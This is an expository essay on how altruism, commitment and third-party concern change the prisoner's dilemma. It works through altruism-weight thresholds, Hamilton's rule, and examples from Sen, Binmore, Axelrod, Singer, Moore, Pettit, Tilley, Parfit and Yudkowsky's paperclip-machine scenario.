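The economist Amartya Sen doubted that a single ranking could capture everything that motivates people. In 1977 he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, your concern is sympathy, and helping the victim also makes you feel better. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you are acting from commitment. Sen thought commitment could lead people to choose an option they expected to be worse for them than another they had. In 1974 he had applied a similar idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners who act as if they cared about each other can both end up better off, even by their actual, selfish preferences.

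A prisoner like this would rank the outcomes just as the prisoner's dilemma requires and still keep silent, without being confused or irrational. Binmore replies that commitment belongs in the payoffs along with everything else. If a prisoner thinks informing is wrong, the theorist should lower that prisoner's payoff in each outcome where they inform.

They had a similar disagreement about apples. Sen describes a polite guest who takes an apple from a bowl that holds two but won't take the last one. The guest seems to prefer an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple. Binmore says the options are badly described, because taking the last apple is a breach of etiquette and taking one of two is not. Lehtinen responds that only somebody who already knows about etiquette can correct the description, because nobody could learn the etiquette from the guest's choices alone.

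Lehtinen then changes the example so that the choices look consistent. A man who hates milk drinks two glasses as the guest of Bedouin hosts, because he has heard that refusing would be very rude. On another visit he can manage only one. An observer who records only whether he drinks milk will conclude that he likes it, yet at home in Germany he always refuses it. Lehtinen also quotes the economist Colin Camerer, who says that revealed preference assumes people never make choices that go against their true preferences, and compares this to an ostrich putting its head in the sand.

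Amadae raises a further difficulty for putting commitment into the payoffs. She argues that game theorists have players judge an outcome without regard to how it came about, as if it could just as well have come from a roll of the dice. This isn't a serious obstacle in the police story, because each entry in the table already corresponds to who testified and who didn't. A theorist can lower the utility of the outcomes in which A informs. But the number then measures what A would choose after taking everything into account, including duty, rather than how well things go for A.

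Much of the disagreement between Sen and Binmore comes from these two meanings of preference. If A ranks outcomes by A's own welfare, A can act against that ranking out of commitment, as Sen says. If the ranking is Hausman's total evaluation, it already includes commitment, and A could depart from it only through weakness or error.

In the late 1970s, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut avoided having to choose by using two tables. The given matrix shows what each person would get if they thought only of themselves. People then transform it, for instance by giving weight to the other person's results or to the future of the relationship, and act on the resulting effective matrix. The prison sentences are a given matrix, and the caring prisoner's ranking of 2, 3, 0 and 1 belongs in the effective matrix. With two tables, we can say that two people faced a prisoner's dilemma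 in the given matrix and that their concern for each other turned it into something else. Binmore could describe the same facts, but he would have to say that there was no prisoner's dilemma.

### Finding the payoffs in real life

In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) ask how often anyone has identified the payoffs in a real situation. They count almost 16,000 academic articles on the prisoner's dilemma since 1960 and find few that use it to explain a particular event in detail. Like Morgan, they think the table explains nothing until a narrative connects it to people's reasons for acting.

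Their main example is the most famous attempt, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1984 explanation of truces in the trenches of the First World War. British and German units facing each other often stopped trying to kill one another, against their commanders' wishes. Axelrod explained this as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that the same units played repeatedly, so a unit that broke the truce could expect retaliation. The truces collapsed when headquarters began ordering raids, because soldiers couldn't pretend to have carried out a raid or arrange a harmless one with the enemy.

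Northcott and Alexandrova compare this account with the historical research Axelrod used. Truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and mostly between ordinary units rather than elite ones, which Axelrod's model doesn't explain. Retaliation was typically three times as strong as the offence, while his model predicts an equal response. The soldiers also came to see keeping a truce as a moral matter, which helped the truces last. Axelrod acknowledged that the simplest way to represent this change would be to alter the players' payoffs. The soldiers may therefore have begun in a prisoner's dilemma and ended up in a different game, although their physical circumstances hadn't changed.

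Northcott and Alexandrova reject the defence that the model only describes behaviour and makes no claims about what soldiers thought. They argue that this would leave out fear, trust and credibility, which make up most of the best explanation available, and that the model still wouldn't match the behaviour. They concede that one case can't prove much, but they report a similar pattern in biology, where reviewers found hardly any natural examples with the right payoffs, often because the animals valued the same result differently. One team of reviewers accepted only a single case, a virus.

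The shortage of confirmed cases is a particular problem if the numbers stand for utilities. A researcher can establish how many soldiers died or how many years a prisoner served, but to show that a situation is a prisoner's dilemma in Binmore's sense, the researcher also needs evidence of how each side ranked the outcomes, which few have collected.

### Selfishness under each reading

When the numbers are years in jail, the police story is a prisoner's dilemma only if the prisoners don't care enough about each other, or about anything else besides their sentences, to change how they rank the outcomes. They need not be completely selfish, and how much concern would change the ranking can be calculated. Altruism can therefore get them out of the dilemma even though the sentences in the table stay the same.

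If the numbers are utilities, the prisoner's dilemma doesn't assume that the players are selfish. It requires only that each player rank the outcomes in a certain order, for whatever reason. The police story is then an example of the dilemma only if the prisoners rank the outcomes that way, as they probably do if they think mostly of their own freedom. The definition leaves open whether people who care a great deal about others could also rank them that way.

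Even careful writers switch between the two readings. Binmore reports that slightly more than half of people cooperate when they first play the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. He must mean a game with money payoffs, because by his own definition anyone who prefers to cooperate is playing a different game.

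## How much must the prisoners care about each other before silence becomes the best choice?

The caring prisoner, who would serve an extra year to spare the accomplice two years but not to spare the accomplice one, has an altruism weight w of at least ½ but less than 1. With the prison sentences in the police story, that weight is enough to make silence the dominant choice. With other sentences, the required weight may be higher or lower, and it can be calculated from T, R, P and S.

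### Two thresholds

Adding w times B's payoff to A's own gives A these utilities in the four outcomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | R + wR | S + wT |
| **A defects** | T + wS | P + wP |

Suppose B is going to cooperate. By defecting, A gains T − R and makes B lose R − S. A does at least as well by cooperating if w times B's loss is no smaller than A's gain, which means

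w ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

Now suppose B is going to defect. By defecting too, A gains P − S and makes B lose T − P, so A does at least as well by cooperating if

w ≥ (P − S) / (T − P).

In both cases, the threshold is A's gain from defecting divided by B's resulting loss. A player whose w equals the threshold is indifferent between defecting and staying silent.

In *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), the political theorist Michael Taylor derives the same two conditions, using separate weights for a player's own payoff and the other player's. He also confirms that altruists still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. R and P are both multiplied by the same positive number, 1 + w, so R stays larger. The game therefore remains a prisoner's dilemma while w is below both thresholds, and cooperating becomes dominant once w is above both.

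Taylor points out that this calculation assumes more than the usual analysis does. Each player must know the other's payoffs and be able to measure them on the same scale as their own. That is easy when both face years in the same prison, but much harder when one stands to lose money and the other a reputation.

### The police story

In the usual police story, testifying always saves A one year and costs B two, so both thresholds are ½. Here are A's utilities for three values of w:

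| | w = ¼ | w = ½ | w = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A testifies, B keeps silent** | −0.75 | −1.5 | −2.25 |
| **Both keep silent** | −1.25 | −1.5 | −1.75 |
| **Both testify** | −2.5 | −3 | −3.5 |
| **A keeps silent, B testifies** | −3 | −3 | −3 |

At w = ¼, A cares about B but is still in a prisoner's dilemma. A ranks the four outcomes in the same order as a selfish prisoner does, and testifying is dominant. At w = ½, A gets the same utility from testifying as from staying silent. At w = ¾, silence is better for A whatever B does, and A ranks the outcomes as the caring prisoner does.

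The gaps between the possible earnings of the two farmers, Anil and Bala, are in the same proportions as the gaps between the prison sentences, so each would need to value his neighbour's earnings half as much as his own before giving up the chemical.

### Between the thresholds

In the police story the two thresholds are equal, so a small increase in w can switch a prisoner's dominant choice directly from confessing to silence. If the thresholds differ, neither choice is dominant when w is between them.

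If the threshold against a cooperator is the lower one, a player whose altruism falls between the two thresholds wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Two such players are in a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

If cooperating with a defector takes less altruism than cooperating with a cooperator, a player whose altruism lies between the two thresholds wants to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. Two such players are in a game of chicken, which has two equilibria. In each, one player cooperates and the other defects.

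Comparing T − R with P − S is enough to show which range a particular game has. The economist Yosuke Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, associates T − R with greed, since it is the gain from taking advantage of a cooperator, and P − S with fear, since it is the loss a player avoids by not cooperating with a defector. In the denominators of the two thresholds, R − S equals fear plus R − P, and T − P equals greed plus R − P. If fear is larger than greed, the threshold against a cooperator therefore has both the smaller numerator and the larger denominator, and increasing altruism first turns the game into a stag hunt. If greed is larger, the game first becomes chicken.

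Taylor also considers negative weights, which describe players who want each other to do badly. Defecting is then always dominant. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as w is above −1, and the temptation to defect is greater than for selfish players. At w = −1 the players care only about the difference between their payoffs, so they are indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, where the difference is zero. Taylor feared that concern for superiority was particularly important in relations between states.

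### Singer's political prisoners

Peter Singer's story is about two political prisoners. If neither confesses, the police will hold them for another three months and then have to let them go. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free at once and the other gets eight years. If both confess, each gets five years.

Singer argues that two self-interested prisoners will both confess and serve five years each, while two who care as much about each other as about themselves will both refuse and be out in three months. A prisoner who cares equally about both (w = 1) tries to minimize the sum of the two sentences. If the other prisoner refuses, confessing leads to a total of eight years and refusing to six months. If the other confesses, confessing leads to a total of ten years and refusing to eight, so refusing is better in both cases. Each prisoner also serves less time than if both had cared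 only about their own sentences.

The prisoners don't need to care nearly this much about each other. Against a prisoner who refuses, confessing saves three months and adds seven years and nine months to the other's sentence. The threshold is 0.25/7.75, or about 0.03, so refusing is better for a prisoner who counts a year of the other's time as twelve days of his own. Against a prisoner who confesses, refusing adds three years to one's own sentence and takes five off the other's, so the threshold is 0.6.

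If their concern for each other is between 0.03 and 0.6, Singer's prisoners are in a stag hunt, where each would stay silent if sure the other would, but confess if sure the other would confess. Selfish prisoners would confess even if they were certain of each other's silence. Singer's prisoners, if they care about each other a little, would confess only if they didn't trust each other to stay silent.

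### Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0

Abstract versions of the game often use the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Against a cooperator, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 2 and lowers the other player's by 3, so the threshold is ⅔. Against a defector, it raises the player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 4, so the threshold is ¼.

A player who values the other's payoff half as much as their own gets a utility of 4.5 from mutual cooperation, but 5 from defecting against a cooperator. Mutual defection gives 1.5, but cooperating with a defector gives 2.5, since the other's 5 counts for half. This player therefore defects against a cooperator but cooperates with a defector, because a small sacrifice gives the other a large benefit.

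Two such players have a problem that the selfish players didn't. Neither wants both to defect, but each would rather be the one who defects. Taylor argues that cooperation is still more likely in chicken than in a prisoner's dilemma, and he thinks that many real problems of providing something for everyone's benefit are games of chicken from the start. Altruism can make cooperating dominant in chicken, but he shows that it can never turn chicken into a prisoner's dilemma.

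### The same ranking, different thresholds

Only the order of the four payoffs matters to selfish players, but altruists weigh one person's gain against another's loss, which makes the amounts matter as well. The versions of the game below all have T > R > P > S, but they require very different degrees of altruism:

| Version | T, R, P, S | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | Game between them |
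|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual police story | 0, −1, −2, −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Osborne's suspects | 0, −1, −3, −4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | none |
| Luce and Raiffa's suspects | −0.25, −1, −8, −10 | 0.08 | 0.26 | stag hunt |
| CORE Econ's suspects | 0, −1, −5, −10 | 0.11 | 1 | stag hunt |
| Singer's political prisoners | 0, −0.25, −5, −8 | 0.03 | 0.6 | stag hunt |
| Abstract payoffs | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | chicken |

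None of the prison stories leads to the game of chicken. Going free instead of serving a short sentence saves a prisoner a year at most, while being the only one to keep silent adds at least a year and often several. The harsher the sentence for the betrayed prisoner, the less altruism it takes for mutual silence to become an equilibrium, because an altruist also considers the other prisoner's loss.

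These figures count every year in prison as equally bad. If a prisoner thinks the first months are far worse than later ones, the numbers in the table should be adjusted before they are used to calculate a threshold.

In an experiment that Hashidate reports, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini kept T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1, and set R at 3, 4, 5 or 6. Selfish players should defect in all four games. As R rises, the threshold against a cooperator falls from 2 to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.2, while the threshold against a defector stays at 0.2. The share of people who cooperated rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. The altruism model predicts a rise, although people who cooperate for other reasons might also do so more readily when mutual cooperation pays better.

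### What each player expects

When neither choice is dominant, a player has to consider how likely the other is to cooperate. Hashidate works out the w needed for any such belief. It is still A's gain from defecting divided by B's loss, but both are now averages over B's two possible choices, weighted by how likely A thinks each is. In Singer's story, depending on what the other prisoner does, confessing saves a prisoner three months or three years and adds seven years and nine months or five years to the other's sentence. If he thinks the other is equally likely to confess or refuse, the required w is 3.25/12.75, or about 0.25.

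A prisoner who cares less than this can still refuse if the other prisoner seems likely enough to refuse too. If w is 0.2, refusing is the better choice when the other prisoner is at least 61% likely to refuse. If w is 0.1, the other prisoner must be at least 83% likely to refuse.

In chicken, by contrast, greater trust makes cooperation less attractive. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and w = ½, a player does better by cooperating only if the other is less than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Above two-thirds, the chance to profit from a cooperator outweighs the player's concern for them.

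Hashidate also considers players who know their own w but not the other's, in a game with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2. The thresholds are ⅓ and 1, and people's weights are assumed to be spread evenly between them. If everyone expects the others to defect, cooperating requires a w of 1, which practically nobody has. If everyone expects the others to cooperate, it requires only ⅓, which everyone has. Either expectation comes true if everyone holds it. Two equally altruistic communities could therefore behave in opposite ways, and an observer who judged their altruism by how often they cooperated would be wrong about at least one of them.

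### Equal weights

At w = 1, each player values the other's payoff as much as their own, so both get the same total for each outcome and rank the outcomes in the same order. A prisoner's dilemma requires the players to rank them differently, since the outcome in which A defects alone is the best for A and the worst for B. With equal weights, that outcome has a utility of T + S for both. Two such players therefore can't be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, however large the temptation or the penalty.

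The philosopher John Tilley gives a version of this argument in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* (1999). He notes that such players show the impartiality that many ethical theories require, but only towards each other, and either might be a complete egoist when playing with anyone else. He also finds that players whose weights are slightly unequal can face a dilemma again.

If each prisoner values the other's payoff as much as their own, the dilemma disappears, but cooperation is dominant only if neither threshold is above 1. This requires two cooperators to get at least as much in total as a cooperator and a defector, and two defectors to get no more than that mixed pair. Kuhn gives both conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He notes that some writers include the first in the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, but he knows of nobody who includes the second.

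CORE Econ's suspects are exactly at the limit of the second condition. If one accuses the other, their sentences total ten years whether or not the other accuses back, so a suspect with w = 1 who expects an accusation is indifferent between silence and accusing. If mutual accusation brought four years each instead of five, accusing back would reduce the total to eight years, and the suspect would do it. Silence would still be the best reply to silence, and both suspects would still prefer mutual silence, with its total of two years, so the game would be a stag hunt.

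Computer simulations give similar results when many people play. In *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (2011), players change their choices one at a time to increase a weighted sum of their own and their co-players' income. When the weights are equal and players rarely choose at random, they settle into the arrangement with the highest total payoff.

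### Which payoffs would trap altruists?

Since the amounts matter, one can also work backward from the utilities of a prisoner's dilemma to material payoffs that would produce them. A commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* did this for people who care half as much about each other as about themselves, starting from utilities of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

The calculation is simplest if the weights add up to one, so that each player counts their own payoff at two-thirds and the other's at one-third. This multiplies every utility by the same number, so it doesn't change any preferences. When both players make the same choice, they get the same payoff, and the weighted average equals that payoff, so 3 and 1 can stay as they are. When only one defects, two-thirds of the defector's payoff plus one-third of the cooperator's must equal 5, and two-thirds of the cooperator's payoff plus one-third of the defector's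 must equal 0. The only solution is 10 for the defector and −5 for the cooperator.

If a lone defector gains 10, a lone cooperator loses 5, and the other payoffs stay at 3 and 1, people who count each other at half are in the same position as selfish people with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The thresholds are now about 0.88 if the other player cooperates and 0.67 if the other defects. One-half is below both, so defecting is still the best choice, as it is for the selfish players. For people who count each other at one-third, the commenter finds that the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs must be 7.5 and −2.5 to produce the same match.

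The general solution is 5/(1 − w) for the defector and −5w/(1 − w) for the cooperator. At w = 0.9, the payoffs must be 50 and −45. They grow in size without limit as w approaches 1, and at w = 1 there is no solution, as the commenter also noticed. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore still possible unless the players care about each other as much as about themselves, but the more they care, the more extreme the payoffs must be.

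### Caring about someone who cares about you

So far each prisoner has cared about the other's sentence. But two brothers who love each other may each want the other to be happy, so each one's happiness may depend partly on the other's. A's utility then depends on B's, which depends on A's, and so on.

Write a and b for the two material payoffs and U and V for the two utilities. If each player counts the other's utility with weight w, then

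U = a + wV and V = b + wU.

Replacing V in the first equation with b + wU gives U = a + wb + w²U, and therefore

U = (a + wb) / (1 − w²).

The top of the fraction is the utility used so far. If w is below 1, the bottom is a positive number that is the same for every outcome, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes or the thresholds. With w = ½, for instance, every utility in the table for the police story is multiplied by 4/3, and the prisoner makes the same choices.

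The exchange of feeling settles down because each round is weaker than the last. When w is one half, A feels half of B's unhappiness about B's own sentence, and A's own unhappiness comes back through B at a quarter of its strength. At w = 1 nothing fades, and the equations have no solution unless a and b add up to zero. Above 1 the bottom of the fraction is negative, so under the formula A would prefer a longer sentence for both prisoners, which is absurd. Ted Bergstrom's *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) studies more generally when utilities that depend on each other lead to definite preferences over outcomes.

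Taylor doubts that anyone goes beyond the first round. If A considers only B's sentence and B's concern about A's sentence, A's utility is a + w(b + wa). A's own sentence now has a weight of 1 + w², so the relative weight of B's sentence falls from w to w/(1 + w²), which is 0.4 when w = ½. An altruist who knows that the other prisoner will suffer on their behalf has an additional reason to avoid a long sentence, and this could change a decision near the threshold.

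### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have an inequality of the same form. In 1964 William Hamilton asked when natural selection would favour behaviour that helps another animal but harms the helper. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, states Hamilton's answer as br > c. Here b is the fitness the helped animal gains, c is the fitness the helper loses, and r is the relatedness between them, which is ½ for full siblings. Fitness is roughly the number of offspring. A gene for helping siblings can spread because the siblings may carry it too.

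Suppose that cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, with b larger than c. Then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Because these changes are the same whatever the other player does, both thresholds are c/b, and a player cooperates when wb > c. This is Hamilton's rule with w in place of r. The police story fits this case, with b = 2 and c = 1.

In 1971 Hamilton applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in a passage that the philosopher Brian Skyrms quotes in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (2002). Hamilton took payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and added half of the sibling's fitness to each animal's own. Mutual cooperation and defecting alone both came to 4½, and mutual defection and cooperating alone both came to 3. He concluded that siblings had no incentive left to "let the partner down". The payoffs have the same spacing as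 the prison sentences, so Hamilton's siblings are exactly at the threshold of ½.

Skyrms objects to adding a share of the partner's fitness to each outcome separately. Suppose you cooperate because of a dominant gene, one that always shows itself in behaviour, and your brother defects. Then he doesn't have the gene, so there is no reason to credit the gene with half of his offspring. The method also gives the wrong answer for clones with T = 7, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Adding the partner's whole fitness turns the game into chicken, so that some clones should defect. But clones always act alike, so each gets 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect.

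Relatedness matters in evolution because it makes an animal's partner more likely to behave as the animal does. Skyrms defines relatedness as a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one, and he derives Hamilton's rule from this for fixed costs and benefits. Biologists disagree about how far the rule applies with other payoffs. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) quotes one view that the rule almost never holds and another that the idea behind it is as general as natural selection. He proposes a family of rules in which the familiar one covers fixed, independent effects.

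Caring about each other changes what two prisoners want, but it doesn't by itself make them more likely to choose the same thing. Adding up the payoffs outcome by outcome is therefore the right method for them, and clones who cared equally about each other but chose independently would be playing chicken. Relatedness also doesn't measure affection. Full brothers have a relatedness of ½, exactly the weight at which a prisoner in the police story stops preferring to testify, but two particular brothers may care about each other much more than that, or not at all.

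## Can unselfish people face a prisoner's dilemma?

In 1982 the philosopher Hillel Steiner wrote that the prisoner's dilemma depends on everyone pursuing "rationally self-interested strategies". The philosopher F. C. T. Moore says Steiner's commentators seemed to accept this, and he thought they were mistaken. He discusses this in *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a web page that reprints his 1985 article "The Martyr's Dilemma".

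If Steiner meant that the players must care only about themselves, he was wrong, because a prisoner whose altruism weight is below both thresholds still does better by testifying. Moore and others go further, describing people who ignore their own interests completely, or who are trying to protect a child or cure the sick, and who still end up with a result they all like less than another they could have had.

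### Two soldiers and a grenade

Moore imagines three people, A, B and C, in a dug-out. A grenade lands close to A and B and some distance from C. A and B must each either jump clear or throw themselves on it. If both jump clear, the blast injures all three. If only one covers the grenade, that person dies, the other is injured and C is unharmed. If both cover it, both are seriously injured and C is unharmed.

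Suppose that A and B are martyrs, by which Moore means that each ignores their own fate and considers only what happens to the other two people. Both think that one injury is the least bad result, followed by two injuries, then one serious injury, then one death. A therefore sees the situation like this:

| | B jumps clear | B covers the grenade |
|---|---|---|
| **A jumps clear** | B and C injured | B dead |
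| **A covers the grenade** | B injured | B seriously injured |

If B jumps clear, A can reduce the number of injured from two to one by covering the grenade. If B covers it, A can save B's life by covering it too. Covering the grenade is therefore dominant for A, and the same reasoning applies to B. But when both cover it, each sees the other seriously injured. Both would have preferred that they had both jumped clear, leaving two people they care about with ordinary injuries.

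Moore reaches the same choice by a more cautious rule called minimax, under which each martyr picks the action whose worst result is least bad. The martyrs don't need this rule, since the table shows that covering the grenade is better for each of them whatever the other does.

Two soldiers who cared only about themselves would both jump clear to avoid death or serious injury, and so they would get the outcome that the martyrs wanted but didn't get.

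In this game, players defect by sacrificing their lives and cooperate by saving themselves. Moore uses this to criticise the moral language people apply to the prisoner's dilemma when they call a lone defector a "traitor" and a lone cooperator a "saint" or a "sucker". The structure of the game doesn't determine which choice is kind.

The example depends on how the martyrs rank injuries. If they thought one serious injury was less bad than two ordinary ones, they would be content with the result of covering the grenade together, and there would be no dilemma.

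### An offer designed for altruists

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* (1985), keeps the police and the cells but changes the offer. His two prisoners are perfect altruists, each concerned only with the other's sentence, and the district attorney knows it. She tells each prisoner how a confession will affect the other. If the full term is four years, her offer comes to this:

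| | B refuses to confess | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses to confess** | A serves 1 year, B serves 1 year | A goes free, B serves 4 years |
| **A confesses** | A serves 4 years, B goes free | A serves 3 years, B serves 3 years |

By confessing, A takes a year off B's sentence, from one year to none if B refuses and from four to three if B confesses. B can do the same for A. If both are altruists, both confess, and each sees the other serve three years, when both could have served one by refusing. Letting them talk wouldn't help because, as Pettit points out, each would break a promise to refuse in order to shorten the other's sentence.

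Only very strong altruists fall into this trap. Confessing adds three years to a prisoner's own sentence and saves the other prisoner one year, so it is the better choice only for someone who cares more than three times as much about the other prisoner as about themselves. Some parents may feel that way about a child, but few people feel that way about an accomplice. Selfish prisoners would not confess here, and neither would prisoners who cared about each other as much as themselves.

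### The altruist's dilemma

A game like Moore's or Pettit's, in which caring about others leads the players to the worse outcome, is an altruist's dilemma. Guerra-Pujol presents it as the opposite of the prisoners' story and credits the idea to a 1968 suggestion by the economist Thomas Schelling.

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn (1996) explains how an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can become a game in which mutual cooperation is worse for both players than mutual defection. This happens when what people produce by cooperating loses so much value that R falls below P. For example, suppose that two people can each spend £1 to give the other £2. The payoffs are T = £2, R = £1, P = 0 and S = −£1, and two selfish players keep their money although both would be better off if both gave. If each pound spent gives the other person only 50p, the payoffs become T = 50p, P = 0, R = −50p and S = −£1.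 Two selfish players still keep their money, but this is now better for both of them, since if both gave, each would be 50p poorer.

Altruists who care more than twice as much about the other person as about themselves will give in the second game, because the other's 50p matters more to them than their own pound. Each then gives up a pound and receives 50p, and both would have preferred that neither had given anything. Raising the cost of the gift has the same effect as reducing its value. Altruists face this dilemma only when a gift costs the giver more than it benefits the receiver and both people are generous enough to give anyway.

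Some critics doubt that these players are altruists in the ordinary sense. Kay Mathiesen used a version of the altruist's dilemma to argue that the prisoner's dilemma is neutral about human motives. Colin Grant replied in *The Altruists' Dilemma* (2004) that Mathiesen's version does not deal with altruism in a full sense, and that the prisoner's dilemma contains a definite view of humanity.

Moore's martyrs are open to a similar complaint. Each cares intensely about the other's body but ignores the other's feelings, although a comrade who cared that much would surely be distressed by the sacrifice. But Tilley argued in 1991 that people who also want each other's altruistic wishes to come true can still face a prisoner's dilemma.

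### Caring slightly too much

In that 1991 paper, Tilley claimed that for any type of preferences, some game would be a prisoner's dilemma for people who have them. In 1999 he withdrew the claim under one natural reading. If two players, Hester and Lester, want only to collect as much money as possible between them, they can't be in a prisoner's dilemma, for the same reason that players with equal weights can't.

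He then showed how little it takes to bring the dilemma back. Hester and Lester now each give a weight of 0.45 to their own money and 0.55 to the other's, and play for these sums:

| | Hester's money | Lester's money | Hester's utility | Lester's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | $20 | $20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Hester defects alone** | $0 | $40 | 22 | 18 |
| **Lester defects alone** | $40 | $0 | 18 | 22 |
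| **Both defect** | $19 | $19 | 19 | 19 |

If Hester defects alone, for instance, her utility is 0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 40 = 22, while Lester's is 0.45 × 40 + 0.55 × 0 = 18. So T = 22, R = 20, P = 19 and S = 18. Defecting means giving up your own money so that the other person gets more. If Lester cooperates, Hester prefers to defect and let him have all $40. If he defects, she would get all $40 by cooperating, but she would rather they had $19 each. Both therefore defect and get $19 each, a dollar less than selfish players, who would both cooperate.

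Weights of 0.45 and 0.55 mean that each player cares about 1.22 times as much about the other as about themselves. In this game, the dilemma arises when the weight on the other person's money is above 0.525. If mutual defection paid $19.90 instead of $19, it would arise above 0.5025. However slightly each player favours the other, some mutual defection payoff just under $20 will create a dilemma. People who care slightly more about themselves can also face one, as the payoffs of 50 and −45 for players with w = 0.9 showed.

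Tilley therefore denies that prisoner's dilemmas arise only for selfish people, or only for people with little altruism, but he agrees that one exact form of altruism rules them out if both players have it. In 1994 C. L. Sheng claimed to solve the dilemma by assuming that the players sympathise with each other. Tilley replied in 1996 that even a high degree of mutual sympathy does not prevent prisoner's dilemmas.

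The exact form requires more than equal weights. Each player must also value the other's gains just as the other does, and both must use the same scale. Two brothers might both want the least total suffering, and so give each other equal weight, but each believe that a year in prison is worse for the other. In effect, each then cares more about his brother than about himself, which is also what caused the problem for Hester and Lester.

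Tilley expects prisoner's dilemmas to be plentiful in real life, because most people are somewhat altruistic but hardly anyone has exactly the kind of altruism that rules them out. His examples show that the dilemmas are possible at any other level of altruism, but not that they are common. Moderately altruistic people avoid some dilemmas that selfish people would face, including the one in the police story. How many real dilemmas remain depends on the payoffs people face, which he doesn't try to measure.

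### Parents, lawyers and governments

The players in the examples so far care about each other. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes people who care about third parties instead.

Suppose two parents can't communicate, and each has a child facing two illnesses, one lasting a week and the other two weeks. Each parent can either save their own child from the shorter illness or save the other parent's child from the longer one. If both parents protect their own children, each child is ill for two weeks. If both protect the other's child, each child is ill for one week. If only one parent protects their own child, that child escapes both illnesses and the other child is ill for three weeks.

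The numbers are the same as in the police story, but they count weeks of a child's illness instead of years in prison. Each parent therefore protects their own child, and both children are ill for longer than necessary.

Parfit also considers parents who want to benefit their children themselves. Another parent can't achieve that aim for you, but can make it easier for you to achieve. If each parent can either make it possible for themselves to benefit their own child or make it possible for the other parent to benefit theirs somewhat more, they face the same problem.

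Parfit thinks such cases are rare between two parents but common among many. Suppose each of ten parents can either give £30 to their own child or contribute it, and each contribution gives every one of the ten children a benefit worth £10. A parent who contributes makes their own child £20 worse off, however many others contribute. If all ten contribute, each child is £70 better off than if none had. If only four contribute, their children are still £10 better off than if nobody had, although each of the four would have done better for their own child by keeping the money. Parfit proposes that parents ought to contribute if they believe enough others will, but he notes that love for their own children gives them no reason to.

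In Parfit's Prisoner's Lawyer's Dilemma, the two prisoners' lawyers make the choice for them. Each lawyer has a duty to put their own client first, so both clients testify, although neither lawyer faces prison. This case avoids the objection that devotion to your own child is a kind of selfishness, since your child's illness makes you miserable too. Governments can face the same dilemma if each puts its own citizens first. "The problem comes from the giving of priority," Parfit writes, and it doesn't matter whether people give it to themselves or to others.

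Common-sense morality, which most of us accept, gives us special obligations to our children, friends, clients and fellow citizens. Parfit calls a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone follows it successfully, everyone achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. Common-sense morality tells each of the parents to keep their own child from harm, and when both succeed in following it, both children suffer more than if neither had. Parfit thinks we should revise common-sense morality for such cases, so that everyone ideally does what would better achieve everyone's aims.

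A defender of common-sense morality could answer that parents who neglect their own children act wrongly, and that the result is unfortunate but not the theory's fault. Parfit thinks this answer fails because the theory gives parents the aim of protecting their children as well as avoiding wrongdoing. He does accept one limit. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If they love their children, they may find it impossible to let one of them die, so together they save two children when they could have saved six. Parfit would still rather they kept that love.

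Parents escape the dilemma if they care enough about other people's children, and the thresholds are the same as for prisoners. With one and two weeks of illness, a parent needs to care half as much about the other child as about their own. With the four children, a third as much is enough. Common-sense morality gives strangers some weight. Parfit agrees, for example, that nobody should save their own child from a bruise instead of saving a stranger's life. But if the two harms are nearly equal, almost any preference for your own child causes the dilemma.

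### Lives against paperclips

Yudkowsky wanted an example in which readers would have the preferences the game requires without pretending. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. To produce it, humans must work with a machine from another dimension that wants the substance for making paperclips. Each side has one chance to seize extra, but doing so destroys some of the substance.

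| | The machine cooperates | The machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | no lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Whatever the other side does, humans can save another billion lives by defecting, and the machine can gain another paperclip the same way. But if both defect, a billion more people die than if both had cooperated, and the machine has one paperclip instead of two.

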